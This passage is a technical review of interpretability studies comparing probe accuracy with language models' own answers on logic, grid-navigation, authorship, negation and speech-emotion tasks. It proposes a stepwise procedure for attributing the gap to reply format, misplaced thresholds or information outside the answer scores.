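They put the remaining gap at 0.076 in AUC for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest, and conclude that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. The gap shrinks less in d′, from 0.83 to 0.33, because differences in AUC are compressed near 1. (When they measured the separation of the two groups directly, the 4B model's margin did as well as the best probe direction. The two measures can disagree if the scores aren't normally distributed.)

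For the 4B model, the probe was right in 95.0% of cases and the model's own answers were right in 93.2%. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 cases that the model got wrong, so it must have been wrong on about 30 cases that the model got right. The probe's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it captures all the information in the model's answers.

Some of the probe's success doesn't require logic. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 with the premises removed, because many of the altered conclusions are implausible by themselves. Villuri and colleagues therefore built a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to verify its final position. The coordinates alone don't show whether the position is correct, and a probe that received only the candidate position scored 0.500.

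On short paths, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.587 (d′ = 0.31), and the probe had an AUC of 0.704 (d′ = 0.76). The output scores therefore had less than half of the probe's sensitivity, so the claim that they contain nearly everything the probe detects fits the logic task much better than the grid task. On longer paths, both were close to chance.

When models write out their own conclusions, it's harder to show that a probe adds anything. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.870 on new structures, against 0.856 for probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could see the errors without access to the activations.

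### Answers that rank texts backwards

A misplaced threshold can make good scores look useless, but it can't make them rank cases in the wrong order. Laubrock found reversed rankings when he asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. He computed d′ from the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, averaged over both orders of the options. These are some of his results with the same prompt for both versions.

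| Model | Texts | d′, base model | d′, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Chat messages | −0.36 | −0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Textbook summaries | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | Newspaper segments | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Chat messages | −0.07 | 0.28 |

In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A new threshold would not help where d′ is negative, though the problem looks like the one Villuri and colleagues repaired. At a d′ of −1.01, a threshold midway between the two groups gives a balanced accuracy of 31%. Moving it in either direction raises accuracy toward 50% but never above it, so the best threshold gives every text the same answer. Reversing the answers would help Gemma on the chat messages but hurt it on the textbook summaries.

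Villuri and colleagues also found that the larger models' margins could reverse in the 30 combinations with arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one case, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, so it had evidently separated the two classes but swapped the letters. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

The reversals in Laubrock's results probably have a different cause. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and difficult sentences as signs of AI writing. But the AI messages in this set were written to sound like a private group chat, and they used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. A model that judges every text by the same signs of AI writing will do well on some texts and worse than chance on others.

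A probe learns from labels which features mark AI writing in a particular set, but a model without labelled examples has to guess. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the models' own d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chat messages. This weakens the claim that the models know who wrote the texts but don't say so.

A training experiment supports the same explanation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its d′ on the newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. On the chat messages, its d′ fell to −0.58, compared with −0.21 with random labels. Its answers to individual chat messages followed the scores of a probe trained on the original model's representations of news texts (rank correlation 0.68). The model had learned to use features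 it already represented, even on the chat messages, where those features favoured the wrong answer.

Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. With three different wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under every wording. So d′ tends to fall across models and prompts, but it may not fall for a given model. In the families with published intermediate checkpoints, most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers.

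### Does a stated base rate move only the criterion?

Separating sensitivity (d′) from bias (c) is useful only if something that should change a model's bias doesn't also change its sensitivity. Laubrock tested this by telling the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated. This gives no information about any single text, so it should change only c.

In many of the 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly the same answer to every text, so the criterion could shift only a little. In 14 comparisons, neither condition was saturated like this. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and d′ changed reliably in 3. If sensitivity had been constant, fewer than one of the 14 would be expected to show a reliable change in d′ by chance. Over all 72 comparisons, d′ changed reliably in 28, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

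The assumption therefore holds approximately. A shift of 0.14 is small relative to Villuri and colleagues' offsets but not negligible relative to an effect of 0.34, so Laubrock compares base and post-trained models only on identical prompts.

When the base rate stated in the prompt rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log odds of "AI" should rise by 2.77 for every text, according to the formula that corrects a probe's intercept for a new base rate. The base models' answer scores moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models' scores moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift differed from text to text. A sentence about base rates in a prompt can therefore move a post-trained model's threshold much further than it should.

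### Post-training that repaired the answers

Post-training had the opposite effect for Laubrock's negated statements about cities, which probes classified almost perfectly in every model. The highest possible d′ in this test was 4.54.

| Model | Probe d′, base model | Answer d′, base model | Answer d′, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
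| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The first two base models answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0. A better threshold would raise OLMo 2's accuracy from about 50% to 66%, assuming equal variances, but would not improve Apertus's.

A probe trained on simple statements without "not" suggests why. Its d′ on the negated statements was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in Apertus, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same probe's d′ on these statements was positive in both models.

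To find where the repair took place, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. By the middle of the network, copying only the activations at the tokens after the statement was enough to repair the base models' answers. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the models use the statement more than how they represent it. But in OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning must have changed that model's representation of the statement as well.

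The training data may explain why post-training helped one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This explanation is tentative, since fine-tuning on a small part of the same conversations did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgments.

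### Attributing each step of the gap

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who finds that a probe does better than a model's answers.

1. Choose one label and one set of held-out cases for every measurement. Keep related cases together, so that no speaker, author or logical structure appears in both the training and the test data.
2. Score the answers that the model generates, and count unreadable replies as errors.
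3. Take the model's scores for the permitted answers on the same cases and choose the highest. Any improvement over step 2 comes from the format of the reply.
4. Refit the decision rule on the training cases. For a yes-or-no question this means fitting one threshold. The improvement over step 3 measures how badly the model's own rule was placed.
5. Train a probe on the same training cases. Its improvement over step 4 is the part that the answer scores don't supply.

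The AUC of the answer scores should be reported alongside step 4. If it is below 0.5, changing the threshold will not help, but a refitted rule that can reverse the scores will appear to fix them. The reversal should be reported as a separate result, because it may not hold on other data.

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) applies these four measurements to five models that process speech. The models classified recordings from two collections by whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Four options give three independent differences between the answer scores, which the refitted rule could combine and shift freely. The table compares three of the paper's ten results with the logic task.

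| Model and task | Generated answers | Highest answer score | Refitted answer scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion | 70.3% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 52.7% | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM, emotion | 27.9% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

A bad threshold explains most of the gap between the model's answers and the probe on the logic task, but not on emotion in speech. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, the threshold accounts for 31.0 of the 39.8 points. For Phi-4-MM on speech, refitting the decision rule recovers only 7.5 of 44.3 points. Across the ten speech results, the gap averaged 27.8 points, of which 9.7 came from the decision rule and 18.1 from information outside the answer scores.

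The reply format made no difference in the speech study, but it did on the logic task. Qwen3-8B's generated answers there were right 84.8% of the time, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing whichever of YES and NO had the higher score raised accuracy to 94.3%. A researcher who skipped step 3 could easily mistake that 9.5-point difference for hidden knowledge.

Peng and Nuchged also tried a correction that needs no labels. They averaged the probability that a model gave each emotion over all recordings, then lowered the scores of the emotions it favored and raised the others. If p̂ₖ is the average probability of emotion k, the amount added to its score is

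bₖ = −ln p̂ₖ + average of ln p̂ over the four emotions

The correction improved the generated answers in all ten cases, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, or 27% to 87% of the gain from refitting with labels. It assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were here. If most recordings really were angry, it would treat a correct tendency to answer "angry" as a bias.

The last step of the procedure is the hardest to interpret, because the probe has thousands of inputs and the refitted rule has three. Peng and Nuchged therefore compared sets with equal numbers of directions in the activations. A classifier trained on directions outside the answer scores could still recognise emotions in speakers it had not encountered, even after they removed the effects of measured acoustic properties.

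They then took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and copied parts of the activations from one to the other. Copying the directions that feed the answer scores changed up to 36% more answers than copying random directions did. Copying directions that don't feed the answer scores changed at most 2.1% more answers than copying random ones. So the probe's extra accuracy comes mostly from information that a trained classifier can extract but that has little effect on the model's own answer.
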